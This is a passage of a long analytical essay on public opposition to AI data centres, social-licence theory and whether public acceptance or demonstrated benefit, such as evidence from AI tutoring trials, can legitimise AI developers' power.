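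Most of the widely quoted figures on blocked projects come from one research firm, Data Center Watch. Its early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. For all of 2025, Osmonbekov gives 48 projects worth $156 billion, a total that The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) attributes to the same firm. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) then counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. The number of opposition groups had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to 833 in 49 states (Data Center Watch, 2026).

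Another common figure is $98 billion. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes give it as last year's figure in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, an article for the World Economic Forum, but don't say who calculated it. They add that it exceeds the total for all previous quarters since 2023, so it probably covers a single quarter, and it may well come from Data Center Watch too. Someone who sees the $98 billion and the $156 billion in different articles could easily mistake them for independent estimates.

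The totals also combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which companies may still build in full. Of the $64 billion in the early report, opponents had blocked $18 billion and delayed $46 billion. By early 2026, opponents were disrupting many more projects, but the average value per project had fallen from over $3 billion in 2025 to under $2 billion.

Politicians have responded to public opposition to data centres. Osmonbekov reports that by July local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on data centre development in 38 states. In August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to scrutinise data centres before letting them connect to the state's grid. Data centres also became a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections. Opposition to them is more bipartisan than opinion on most issues in American politics. YouGov found that 64 per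 cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby.

### Is it about AI?

Most of the stated reasons for opposing data centres would apply to any large, noisy building that uses a lot of water. In its early report, Data Center Watch listed higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. One resident, talking to local media about the improvements the grid needs, asked, "who does that cost go to? It doesn't go to the developer". The worry has some basis. US electricity consumption barely grew for fifteen years, then rose by about 1.7 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, and the federal Energy Information Administration says data centres are helping to drive demand.

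RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll on how higher energy bills would affect support for a new local data centre. When the question did not mention bills, 37 per cent would support a centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Adding the first $5 therefore reduced support more (14 points) than raising the charge from $5 to $50 did (11 points). Since $5 a month would ruin few households, people may have objected more to paying anything for someone else's business than to the amount.

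However, only 8 per cent of the Americans who oppose data centres live near one, and 48 per cent of adults think new ones are bad for the country, about twice as many as think they are good for it. This could be hostility to AI, but people who live far from a data centre can have other reasons to object. A utility can spread the cost of a new power line over customers a long way from the site, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact has also grown over the past year.

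Young adults' views offer a rough test of whether people oppose data centres because they oppose AI. In Britain, people aged 18 to 24 are among the most likely to want generative AI gone and to want new data centres blocked, which suggests that the two attitudes go together. In the United States, adults under 30 are roughly as worried about AI as older adults but more willing to have a data centre nearby (32 per cent, against about 22 per cent). American opposition to data centres, at least, therefore seems to be mostly about land, water and electricity. To settle the question, a pollster would have to ask about an equally large plant that made something else.

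### What the opposition has changed

Industry leaders have acknowledged public opposition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Time* in August, "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the industry must "earn the social permission to consume energy", and that acceptance depends on real and broad economic benefits.

Companies have also made promises. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes cite Microsoft's Datacentre Community Pledge and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge (ratepayers are a utility's customers), which several large technology companies signed in 2026. They want developers to go further and design for the neighbours from the start, with stable electricity prices, careful water use, routes into jobs and better local infrastructure. They argue that projects go faster when communities feel respected, so this is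 again advice on winning acceptance, and it doesn't cover what to do if a community refuses.

The opposition has had much less effect on how much the companies plan to build. By September 2025 OpenAI's Stargate programme had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, several times the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Osmonbekov, the company has since added more than 1 gigawatt in Michigan, a project in Georgia with a contract for 3.2 gigawatts of power, and about 8 gigawatts in southern Ohio. It is planning beyond its original target of 10 gigawatts, and the executive in charge of computing power said OpenAI should, if anything, have bought a lot more of it.

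It is harder to tell whether the projects that residents stopped were built elsewhere, because a count of stalled projects doesn't track what the companies did next. In at least one case, in Michigan, construction continued despite the town's vote. The opposition has clearly made building more expensive, both by delaying it and by pushing companies to offer to cover costs that other customers might have paid. That is a real gain for residents who objected to higher bills, but those who objected to AI have gained almost nothing, because the company will train its models at another site.

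### Three explanations of the distrust

The explanation that suits the industry best is that people dislike AI because nobody has explained it to them properly. Altman's phrase "right now, at least" allows for the dislike to be temporary. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes think AI may have a wider trust gap than other industries partly because it is moving faster than public understanding, but they also say a social licence is more than a communications challenge.

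People who know more about AI mostly don't like it better, which counts against the hope that understanding will bring acceptance. Young people in Britain use AI more than older people but are also more likely to limit their use of it. The researcher Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the King's College London report, says that even the people who use it most are ambivalent. Among Americans who had heard a lot about data centres, 67 per cent thought them mostly bad for household energy costs. England's care.data programme rested on a similar hope and was abandoned.

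Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gave a different diagnosis in a post on X in August. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and always suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He wrote that marketing cannot undo this distrust. People would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer as deceptive, and "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Amodei denied that gloomy talk by individual executives was to blame. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

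The polls partly support the view that distrust of AI is part of a general crisis of trust. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, a higher share than for the companies, and Labow found that 39 per cent trust neither party to handle it well. But people don't distrust all large organisations and new technologies equally. When King's College London researchers asked people in Britain to rate various institutions and technologies, 63 per cent were positive about the National Health Service, 51 per cent about wind turbines and 29 per cent about AI. Blaming a general crisis of trust is also convenient for any particular company, because it implies that the problem existed before the company did.

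A third possibility is that people understand the bargain reasonably well and think it a poor one. Another survey by King's College London found that 65 per cent of the British public, and 58 per cent of employers, expect AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a similar view in America, where the public expects high earners and technology giants to gain and low-paid workers to be at risk. If people expect to pay more for electricity, and perhaps lose their jobs, so that a distant company can sell a product, better publicity would not remove their reason for refusing.

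This explanation fits the data-centre conflict best, because opinion there changes with the terms on offer, as the $5 question showed. People can judge the terms reasonably on the available evidence and still be wrong. They can check an electricity bill, but their expectations about jobs over the next twenty years are forecasts, and most people who hold them have not lost a job to AI.

Trust still matters on this account, because people have to decide whether to believe an offer before they can weigh it. In August, after the Ratepayer Protection Pledge had been signed, Altman was still conceding that people hated data centres. That makes sense if residents are waiting to see their bills. It is also a problem for Amodei's remedy. A cure for cancer would prove that AI can do enormous good, and it might well improve people's opinion of the company that found it, but a family in Ohio would still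 not know from it who had paid for the power lines.

### Where AI stands on the pyramid

Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid runs from refusal through acceptance and approval to identification. AI products have reached acceptance among their users, who see a benefit for themselves, which is usually enough for that level. However, relatively few Americans expect AI to be good for society, and most lack confidence in the companies, so approval is probably uncommon even among satisfied users. The half of American adults who do not use chatbots are harder to place, because some object and others may simply have no use for one.

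In most of the United States, people would withhold a social licence from a new data centre. Polls show large majorities against one, including Republicans as well as Democrats. But these polls are mostly about hypothetical data centres, whereas the mining surveys covered people who already lived near a mine, many of whom were content. Communities that have had a quiet data centre and its tax revenue for ten years might be content too.

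It is hardest to judge whether the development of more capable AI has a social licence, because pollsters ask about its pace and hardly ever about whether people would permit it. Around two-thirds of Americans think it is going too fast, and between a fifth and a quarter are satisfied with its pace. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence also found very little support for unregulated development. Most Americans therefore seem not to accept development as it is now going, though they may accept a slower and better-regulated version.

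AI development may not even have crossed the pyramid's first boundary, because most Americans have little confidence that the companies will act responsibly or that the government will regulate them effectively. Ortutay and Sanders report that some of the companies' leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted the idea for fear of losing ground to China. Americans who want AI to develop more slowly would therefore have to persuade the White House as well as the developers.

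## Does public acceptance make an AI developer's power legitimate?

Suppose opinion turned, and large majorities came to accept what AI developers are doing. The companies would face fewer protests and probably gentler laws. It is less clear that they would then have a right to their power, or that they lack that right now because so many people object. The argument that acceptance makes the difference has three premises:

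1. AI developers exercise power over people who never authorised it.
2. Anyone who exercises power over people owes them a justification.
3. The continuing acceptance of those people supplies the justification.

If all three premises are true, a developer with a social licence has normative as well as perceived legitimacy. To show that a developer *without* one is not entitled to its power, the argument needs a stronger third premise, that only acceptance could justify that power.

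### Power without authorisation

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that AI systems already govern people. They rank what people read, filter job applicants and determine which claims get attention first. The companies that develop the most capable models also write the rules for what those models will and will not do, and these rules affect everyone who uses a product built on the models.

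A customer who dislikes one chatbot's refusals can switch to another, so for that customer the developer may need no more authorisation than a newspaper needs to choose what to print. A job applicant, however, never chose the software an employer uses. The employer holds much of the power in that case, but if most employers in a trade use the same model, its quirks will affect the applicant's chances with all of them. The premise is most clearly true when a developer decides whether to release a system that might help someone build a weapon, because switching to a competitor doesn't protect anyone from that.

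However many users accept an AI developer's terms of service, their agreement does not authorise its power over everybody else. Supporters of coal seam gas in Queensland claimed that the industry had a social licence because it had signed more than 4,000 access agreements with landholders. *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada* (Colton, Corscadden et al., 2016) cites the researchers Lacey and Lamont, who replied that each contract only set the terms for entering one property. Many people who owned no such land were still democratically entitled to a view.

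### What kind of justification?

Contractarians can readily explain the second premise. They hold that power is legitimate if it rests on terms that the people under it agree to, or could agree to. On this view, a social licence is the agreement, usually unspoken, that makes a company's particular project legitimate.

Social contract theories differ over why people would agree to the terms. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, each party agrees because the terms serve its interests. A developer would have to offer each group enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but a group that could neither help nor hinder the developer might get nothing. In 1793, Immanuel Kant proposed judging a law by whether a whole people could consent to it. The contract is only a way of testing the law, so nobody need ever have made it.

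Freelance translators, for example, cannot stop anyone from training a language model, so a Hobbesian bargain could leave them out. A developer that applied Kant's test would need a reason that the translators could accept too. Much of the advice to companies on winning a social licence is closer to Hobbes. Candelon and colleagues' rule for balancing stakeholders, for instance, starts from each group's existing influence.

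Kant's version supports the second premise but casts doubt on the third. If legitimacy depends on what people *could* agree to, then what they actually accept does not settle it. The townspeople who trusted the smelter accepted the company, but they would hardly have agreed to having lead in their wells. But someone has to work out what people could agree to, and a developer that does this alone will tend to conclude that they would agree to its plans, so asking them is an obvious check.

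### From "accepted" to "acceptable"

*Practitioner Summary IV*, a short guide to social licence, sets out the step in the third premise, which makes the ethical question of whether an operation is acceptable depend on the factual question of whether key communities accept it. The term "social licence" did not always have this moral meaning. Breakey (2023) recounts in *The Social Licence to Operate* that Jim Cooney used it to mean a business risk, and that people only later began to mean that a company *ought* to have a community's acceptance.

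Dare (2023), in *The Normativity of Social Licence*, argues that both supporters and critics have assumed that the step from public acceptance to legitimacy is easy. In Dare's view, neither the comparison with ordinary licences nor writing a moral requirement into the definition of social licence justifies that step. A driving licence gives someone a right to drive because the law authorises an office to issue it. Saying that the residents of a valley license a mine in the same way assumes that they have similar authority, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Dare concludes that a community's approval may be one factor in whether a practice ought to go ahead, but cannot settle the question.

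Colton and colleagues compared three families of theory about social licence, found the idea of legitimacy at the centre of each, and proposed treating the two terms as essentially synonymous. This would make the third premise true by definition, but it would not establish whether an organisation is entitled to act. The best-known definition they cite, by the sociologist Mark Suchman, is of perceived legitimacy, a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of its society. Legitimacy is also the wider idea, because people can ask whether a regulator or a protest group is legitimate, but only the company needs a social licence.

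One of the three theories, from research on renewable energy, does help with AI. It separates the general public's support for a technology (socio-political acceptance) from a community's acceptance of a nearby project and from market acceptance by customers and investors. Researchers drew these distinctions after noticing that people who favoured wind power in polls often opposed wind farms near them. AI developers have a great deal of market acceptance. But the third premise requires acceptance from everyone under the developer's power, including people who buy nothing from it, and American polls suggest that AI has much less of this broader acceptance.

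### Why a well-behaved system can lack legitimacy

"Alignment" is the technical work of making an AI system pursue the right goals and behave safely. Abiri starts from the claim that even complete success at alignment would not settle who had the right to choose the goals. Similarly, a stranger who moved into a block of flats and began to run it well would still owe the residents an explanation of who had authorised this.

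Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public came to ask why a few companies should set the conditions of speech. But part of the backlash was about how the platforms performed, which makes the example weaker than Abiri suggests. Many critics thought the platforms' systems did harm by spreading falsehoods or keeping teenagers awake.

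Companies have tried to answer the complaint by imitating public institutions. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri grants that such a body can make a company's use of its power fairer and less arbitrary. But it cannot justify Meta having that power in the first place, nor could a developer justify its own power by writing an admirable set of principles for its model.

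Abiri looks to law for a remedy and distinguishes two things it can contribute. *Thin legality* consists of law's outward forms: public, stable rules, announced in advance, which trained officials apply consistently. For AI this would mean published documentation, numbered versions with a change log, and public registers of systems in use. These forms make power look less arbitrary, and there is some evidence that they also make it seem more legitimate. Abiri cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that in China legality raised the perceived legitimacy of government policies, including online censorship, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair and respectful treatment raised it more.

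The Chinese result is also a good counterexample to the third premise. If orderly procedure makes people more willing to accept censorship, their acceptance can hardly be what makes censorship right. Abiri warns of this danger as "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes policies and holds consultations that do not constrain what it does.

*Thick legality* means that people can see the rules as their own, because institutions that represent them wrote the rules, gave reasons and left room for challenge. In Abiri's main example, the public adopts and revises a constitution for AI models, instead of the company writing one. Regulators could also supervise an industry code.

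Three principles follow, and they are easiest to see in a small case, such as a city that uses a model to rank applications for social housing.

*Integration* means making the rules in an institution that people already recognise as entitled to make them. The elected council, not the developer's policy team, would decide whether a large family comes before a disabled person living alone. The council would publish its reasons and set a date for revising the rules.

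*Familiarity* means that ordinary people can find the rules and roughly predict how the system will treat them. Applicants would get a short, plain-language rulebook whose categories did not change every month. Abiri adds that explanations should take a form that people in the country already trust, such as a public hearing, a court-style judgment or a report by an expert body. Publishing everything is no substitute, since a thousand pages of disclosure may leave people more confused.

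*Contestation* means that people can get a credible review of a decision. A rejected applicant could appeal to an impartial body with access to the system's records and the power to change the result, and would get an answer by a published deadline. Successful appeals would also inform the rules. Abiri warns that if appeals never change anything, people learn to see the process as a performance.

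Abiri defines legitimacy as recognition by the governed, so the principles are advice on how to get people to believe that a developer's power is rightful. A censor could use some of the same advice. But people have good grounds for that belief if they helped write the rules, can find them and sometimes win an appeal. That seems a better reason to adopt the principles than the prospect of less resistance, though Abiri leaves aside whether the power actually is rightful.

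The principles fit some decisions better than others. A decision to train a more dangerous model has no rejected applicant who could appeal, so people would need a chance to contest it before the training run.

### Can a company manufacture acceptance?

Mining companies have tended to write about a social licence as something they already have. Colton and colleagues describe a study in which Parsons and Moffat searched 62 sustainability reports by 19 companies and found 133 mentions of a social licence or a licence to operate. The companies wrote about maintaining one 83 times, acquiring one 32 times and losing one 6 times. No company discussed what would happen if it failed to get one.

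Owen and Kemp (2013), whom Colton and colleagues quote, call it "circular logic" when a company cites its social licence to show that it has met people's expectations, whether or not it has responded to them. The term can then "disguise or silence opposition". According to NEMO's *What is the value of the ‘Social License to Operate’ concept*, researchers from Wageningen and Leuven reviewed the recent literature and concluded that social licence, as companies often practise it, does little to make mining more legitimate.

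Breakey replies that companies can abuse any moral term, and that "social licence" is only easier to abuse because it is so vague. That is true, and it suggests that acceptance should count only if people knew the important facts and could have refused. Payment doesn't always invalidate acceptance. A data-centre operator can pay its neighbours to compensate them for noise, but a majority vote shouldn't count as acceptance if the operator paid the rest of the town to outvote the three streets that can hear the fans.

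This answers the objection, but if acceptance has to meet conditions of this kind, acceptance alone no longer justifies the power.

### The Canadian pipeline dispute

Canadian critics of social licence have worried instead that opponents of a project could abuse the idea. The company Enbridge wanted to build the Northern Gateway pipeline from Alberta to the Pacific coast. After more than four years of study and hearings, a review panel recommended approval with 209 conditions, and the federal government agreed. But residents of Kitimat, where the pipeline would have ended, voted against it, and about 150 First Nations had spoken out against it. Some national politicians promised to stop the project because it had no social licence.

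Colton and colleagues disagreed about whether Canada's regulatory system had failed, and set out rival cases. The case for the system is that elected legislatures created the review process, whereas nobody elected the protesters or knows how many people they speak for. If politicians can discard the result whenever protest is loud enough, the law no longer constrains them. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) likewise argues that social licence threatens the rule of law, because it treats a lawful decision as invalid until the project has also won a social licence. In a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, Newman called it a new source of power for activists. There is also a commercial concern that a group able to block a project can demand far more than the harm would justify.

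Breakey takes these concerns seriously but points out that the law is not always neutral. Industries sometimes capture their regulators, and a large company can afford litigation that scattered citizens cannot. When the usual channels fail, citizens can get the government's attention by withdrawing an industry's social licence. Breakey thinks a representative government then has a duty to at least look harder at the industry's standards and conduct.

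Public refusal then becomes a reason for somebody accountable to reopen a decision and make it again, which is much weaker than a veto. The Centre for Public Impact, writing about the same Canadian disputes, also leaves the final choice to a government that answers to the public. *Countering Corporate Power Through Social Control* (Haines, Bice and colleagues, 2022) examines social pressure as both a complement to law and an alternative to it. The rule-of-law objection applies mainly to social pressure as an alternative. Northern Gateway itself ended lawfully. In 2016 a court quashed the approval because the government had not consulted First Nations properly, and a newly elected government then rejected the pipeline.

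The objection is weaker for AI in any case. Developers have not had to go through a four-year review by a public panel before training a new model, so their opponents have no panel decision to override.

### Majorities and minorities

A majority can accept something that harms a few people. Suppose employers screen applicants with software that conducts spoken interviews, and it works well for nearly everyone but marks down people who stammer. A survey would show strong support for the software, but people who stammer would still have grounds for complaint.

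Canadian law shows one way to deal with this. Colton and colleagues stress that First Nations are rights holders whose rights go far beyond a social licence. The government must consult them before it does anything that might damage their rights. Where a First Nation has proved its title to land, the government needs its consent. It can override a refusal only if it has consulted and accommodated the group, has a compelling objective, and respects its special duty to the group, which includes impairing the right as little as possible. A favourable opinion poll would not remove any of these requirements.

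Similar protections for people whom AI systems treat badly would limit what a majority could license. Somebody would have to decide which interests to protect, since giving every group with a grievance a veto would bring back the problem of excessive demands. Courts and legislatures already make such decisions, with mixed success. Whoever decides, people who stammer still have a claim even if everyone else is content.

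### Who is the public?

Breakey distinguishes communities of place, such as the people who live along a river, from communities of interest, such as an international campaign to protect it. Even for a mine, it can be hard to say whose acceptance matters. Canada's energy regulator could at least start with a map when it had to decide who was "directly affected" by a pipeline, but for the most capable AI systems, nearly everyone's acceptance may matter.

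Abiri doubts that any single global arrangement could win recognition everywhere, and proposes layered rules instead. A national or municipal body would write a model's basic rules, and other places would add their own. This could work quite well for what a chatbot tells people about religion or elections, but it does not work for dangers that cross borders, such as pandemics, because a country cannot exempt itself from them by adding a local rule.

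People who are not yet born cannot accept or refuse anything, but the law can still protect them to some extent. Where a First Nation holds title to land, the Canadian government may not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefit. A judge can apply that rule without knowing what those generations would say. Kant's test is also more useful here than actual acceptance, because one can ask whether future people could reasonably agree to an arrangement, even if the question is hard to answer.

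Uncertainty about who an AI system affects does not justify ignoring people it clearly affects, such as workers whose jobs it is replacing now. But if power were legitimate only when everyone it affected had accepted it, no developer or government could ever hold legitimate power.

### Elections as authorisation

Developers operate under the laws of elected governments, so if those governments allow a system, voters have perhaps already authorised it through their representatives.

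Colton and colleagues also give the case against relying on elections. Elections are held about every four years, party programmes leave out most of the detail, and elected members usually vote with their party. Voters in British Columbia elected a Liberal government without knowing that it would open parks to pipelines or exempt a large dam from the utilities regulator's oversight. The example only partly supports the case, because any government has to decide things its manifesto never mentioned.

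A better reply is that an election can authorise only what the government decides. If a legislature has never considered whether a company may build a system more capable than any human, its silence is weak permission. American voters also have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of Kenyans.

When a government has not taken up a question, people raise it wherever they can. Campaigners petitioned Canada's energy regulator to count greenhouse gas emissions from the oil sands in its review of another pipeline, and said they had some 100,000 supporters. The regulator had no mandate to make climate policy, but the campaigners had nowhere else to take their complaint. People who object to AI at a planning meeting about a data centre are in much the same position, because the board can rule on noise and water but not on what the company trains there.

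When a government makes a decision openly, gives its reasons and allows appeals, the decision can be legitimate even if most people dislike it. For example, a fair process may rightly put a prison in a town that doesn't want one. Abiri's principle of integration depends on institutions of this kind, so elected government is better seen as a way to authorise AI than as proof that AI is already authorised.

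### What acceptance can establish

Public acceptance is evidence that an AI developer's power is legitimate, and the strength of that evidence depends on how people came to accept the power. This view is close to Dare's. Acceptance is not sufficient for legitimacy, because people can accept a power through ignorance or pressure, or at someone else's expense. Nor is it strictly necessary, because a fair public decision can be legitimate but unpopular.

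Public acceptance is strong evidence of legitimacy when the people who bear the harm know the main facts, could refuse without losing much, and accept anyway. Silence is much weaker evidence. Studies summarised by Colton and colleagues found that small American trucking firms felt very little social pressure over their environmental record, mainly because the public hardly noticed them. An AI supplier whose name appears on no product may face little pressure for the same reason.

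Refusal is usually more informative than silence, though it can rest on a false rumour. When people refuse, whoever holds the power owes them an answer, and probably should not hold that power if they have no good answer. It is therefore close to a necessary condition for legitimacy that people have a real chance to object and to get a reasoned reply that could change the decision, though they need not have a veto.

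Most Americans lack confidence that AI companies will act responsibly, so developers in the United States cannot rely on public acceptance to make their power legitimate. They have to justify that power by showing what the public gains and why the gains are worth the risk.

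## What public benefit must a developer show?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned that the AI industry had to start changing outcomes for people, communities and countries. Otherwise, he said, the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to turn a scarce resource like energy into tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He wanted better health and education, a more efficient public sector, and more competitive companies, large and small.

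By this standard a billion users are not enough, because people can use a product without being healthier or better taught. But the remark leaves open how big the improvement has to be, and for whom. A usable test would need four parts:

- *The benefit is real.* Somebody has measured an improvement, and not just forecast one or counted users.
- *It would not have come anyway.* People are better off than they would have been with the next best option, such as a cheaper program or another company's model.
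- *It reaches those who bear the costs*, such as a data centre's neighbours or workers whose jobs disappear.
- *It outweighs those costs.*

Digital Watch's summary of the talk includes one of Nadella's examples, a farmer in rural India who used an early GPT model to find out about farm subsidies in the local language. The benefit is real if the farmer got the money, though it might have come anyway if someone else could have helped with the forms. It does not reach people in Ohio who pay for a data centre's power lines. The benefit seems to justify the electricity used, since a few questions need very little, but the calculation must also include a share of the electricity used to train the model.

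The second part is awkward for developers, who sometimes defend risky work by saying that a competitor would do it if they didn't. The same argument applies to the benefits. If it is true, the competitor would also have delivered most of them, and the developer can take credit only for the difference.

### The rule for health data

England has a similar test for organisations that want to use patients' records without their consent, for something other than those patients' own care. The National Data Guardian, an independent official who advises on the use of health and care data, set it out in *What do we mean by public benefit?* (2022) after a dialogue with more than 100 members of the public. The test defines public benefit as a "net good" to the public, one that the associated risk does not outweigh. A company's profit does not count by itself, though a proportionate profit is acceptable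 if the public gains too. Evaluators should always ask whether there is a lower-risk way to do the same thing. They should also bear in mind that leaving the data unused can be the riskier choice, an argument AI developers also make about delaying AI.

One of the worked cases closely resembles AI development. A company wants data on 15 million hospital inpatients to test an algorithm that sorts patients by risk, and hopes to sell the finished tool to the NHS. It cannot show that the tool will work or say what it will cost. The evaluators accept that such exploratory work can be for the public benefit, but the company has to show at set points what the public has gained so far. It loses access to the data if it becomes clear that the public will not benefit.

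The guidance is laxer than the four-part test in two ways. It accepts a benefit that can be identified but not yet measured. It also allows the benefit to go to a section of the public, such as people with a rare disease, who need not be the people whose privacy is at risk. That seems reasonable when each patient bears a small risk to privacy, but less so when somebody loses their livelihood.

The guidance is much stricter about who decides than anything AI developers face. The company applies, and the body that controls the data judges the application. People in the dialogue wanted lay members to have as much say as the professionals, and wanted to see the reasoning, for example in published minutes. A developer that trains a model on its own chips has no such body to satisfy, so it usually judges its own claim of public benefit.

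### Three trials of AI tutors

Education is one of the few items on Nadella's list for which researchers have run several large randomised trials of AI products. Researchers choose at random who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. They report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

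The most encouraging result comes from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and year group, half of the maths classes used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, in a mode designed to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. Students worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had designed. The other classes had ordinary lessons from teachers who had received the same training. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, developed and ran the tests.

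The Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more than the others, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, on Google DeepMind's website, Ghahramani (2026) presents the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Eight weeks can equal that many years because the comparison is with low- and middle-income countries, where on these figures a year of school adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD.

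Students who were already good at maths gained the most. Each extra standard deviation (SD) of prior skill added 0.195 SD to the effect. If that relationship is linear, a student one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and a student one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges this problem in both the report and the announcement.

The Tennessee trial was longer, and its results were less favourable to AI. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed remedial maths classes in 18 middle schools for two years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy, a free learning site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, which in 14 schools included using other maths software. The programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year.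 For a student who took part throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14.

These gains are about what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from Khan Academy without any AI. Most students hardly used the tutor. The median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers, or clicks on a suggested prompt.

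Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, thinks 0.14 is the figure that matters. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he describes it as the result for students who stayed in the programme for the whole second year. But Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by scaling up the overall result to account for students who had left. They avoided directly comparing those who stayed because students leave when they catch up, so an effective programme loses the students who improve most. Khan acknowledges how little students used the tutor, and says the site has since been redesigned to make it part of the exercises.

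An AI tutor seems to have harmed students' grades at the University of Maryland. In a trial covering 2,379 students, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors a course assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor in comparisons between sections of the same course, and 0.29 SD lower across all courses, though the statistical evidence for the second result was weaker. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

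Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor caused the 0.29 SD drop. Only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever opened it, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of answering them. If the drop had come entirely from the students who used it, they would have lost nearly two standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. Perhaps an official AI tool encouraged students to rely on other chatbots too, or perhaps the instructors in the two groups differed by chance, which is a real possibility with only 30 of them.

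### What the trials entitle a developer to say

Google can fairly say that maths scores in one district of Sierra Leone rose more with lessons that trained teachers built around Gemini than with ordinary lessons. This meets the first part of the test. The case is incomplete on the second part, because the ordinary classes were not given devices with a different program to use in pairs. Google could not say that Gemini helps those who are furthest behind, and in its report it credits the teachers with a role as essential as the software's.

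Khan Academy can say that its practice programme modestly helped children who were behind, but not that the AI made the difference. The programme cost roughly $15 per student per year, far less than intensive human tutoring, which often costs several thousand. The Maryland trial is not evidence of a benefit, but it is also poor evidence against tutoring, since so little tutoring took place.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked for the study before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students, which is one thing the university got right. The article also describes an Arizona study of another tutor, Goblins, in which students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. A developer could advertise that result, but the study did not randomise students, and the keen ones may have done better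 anyway.

The wider evidence is moderately favourable. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the average effect on learning across 14 other experiments at 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. In its own experiment, the gain faded over time. A developer could therefore claim that AI can help people learn, as long as it also says that the result depends heavily on how teachers and students use it.

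But a developer could not use any of this to justify building a more capable model. The students in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then 3.0 Pro, and the Maryland assistant ran on a model that was already old. Schools could keep using such models even if all development stopped. To claim better teaching as a benefit of its next model, a developer would have to show that it teaches noticeably better than the models schools already have. The Tennessee results make this doubtful, because those students were held back by not asking the tutor for help, and a more capable tutor may not change that.

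### Who receives the gains?

At Davos, Nadella said that if AI raised productivity one company and one country at a time, there would be "surplus everywhere". Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, asked whether surplus meant fewer workers. His question falls under the third part of the test, and answering it requires a different kind of evidence than a classroom trial provides.

A common measure is labour's share of income, the part of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the second quarter of 2026 the US share was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares this with 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and reports that corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the same quarter of 2026.

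Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), published in December, gives an even lower figure and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of US income. This figure uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that workers lost three points in three months.

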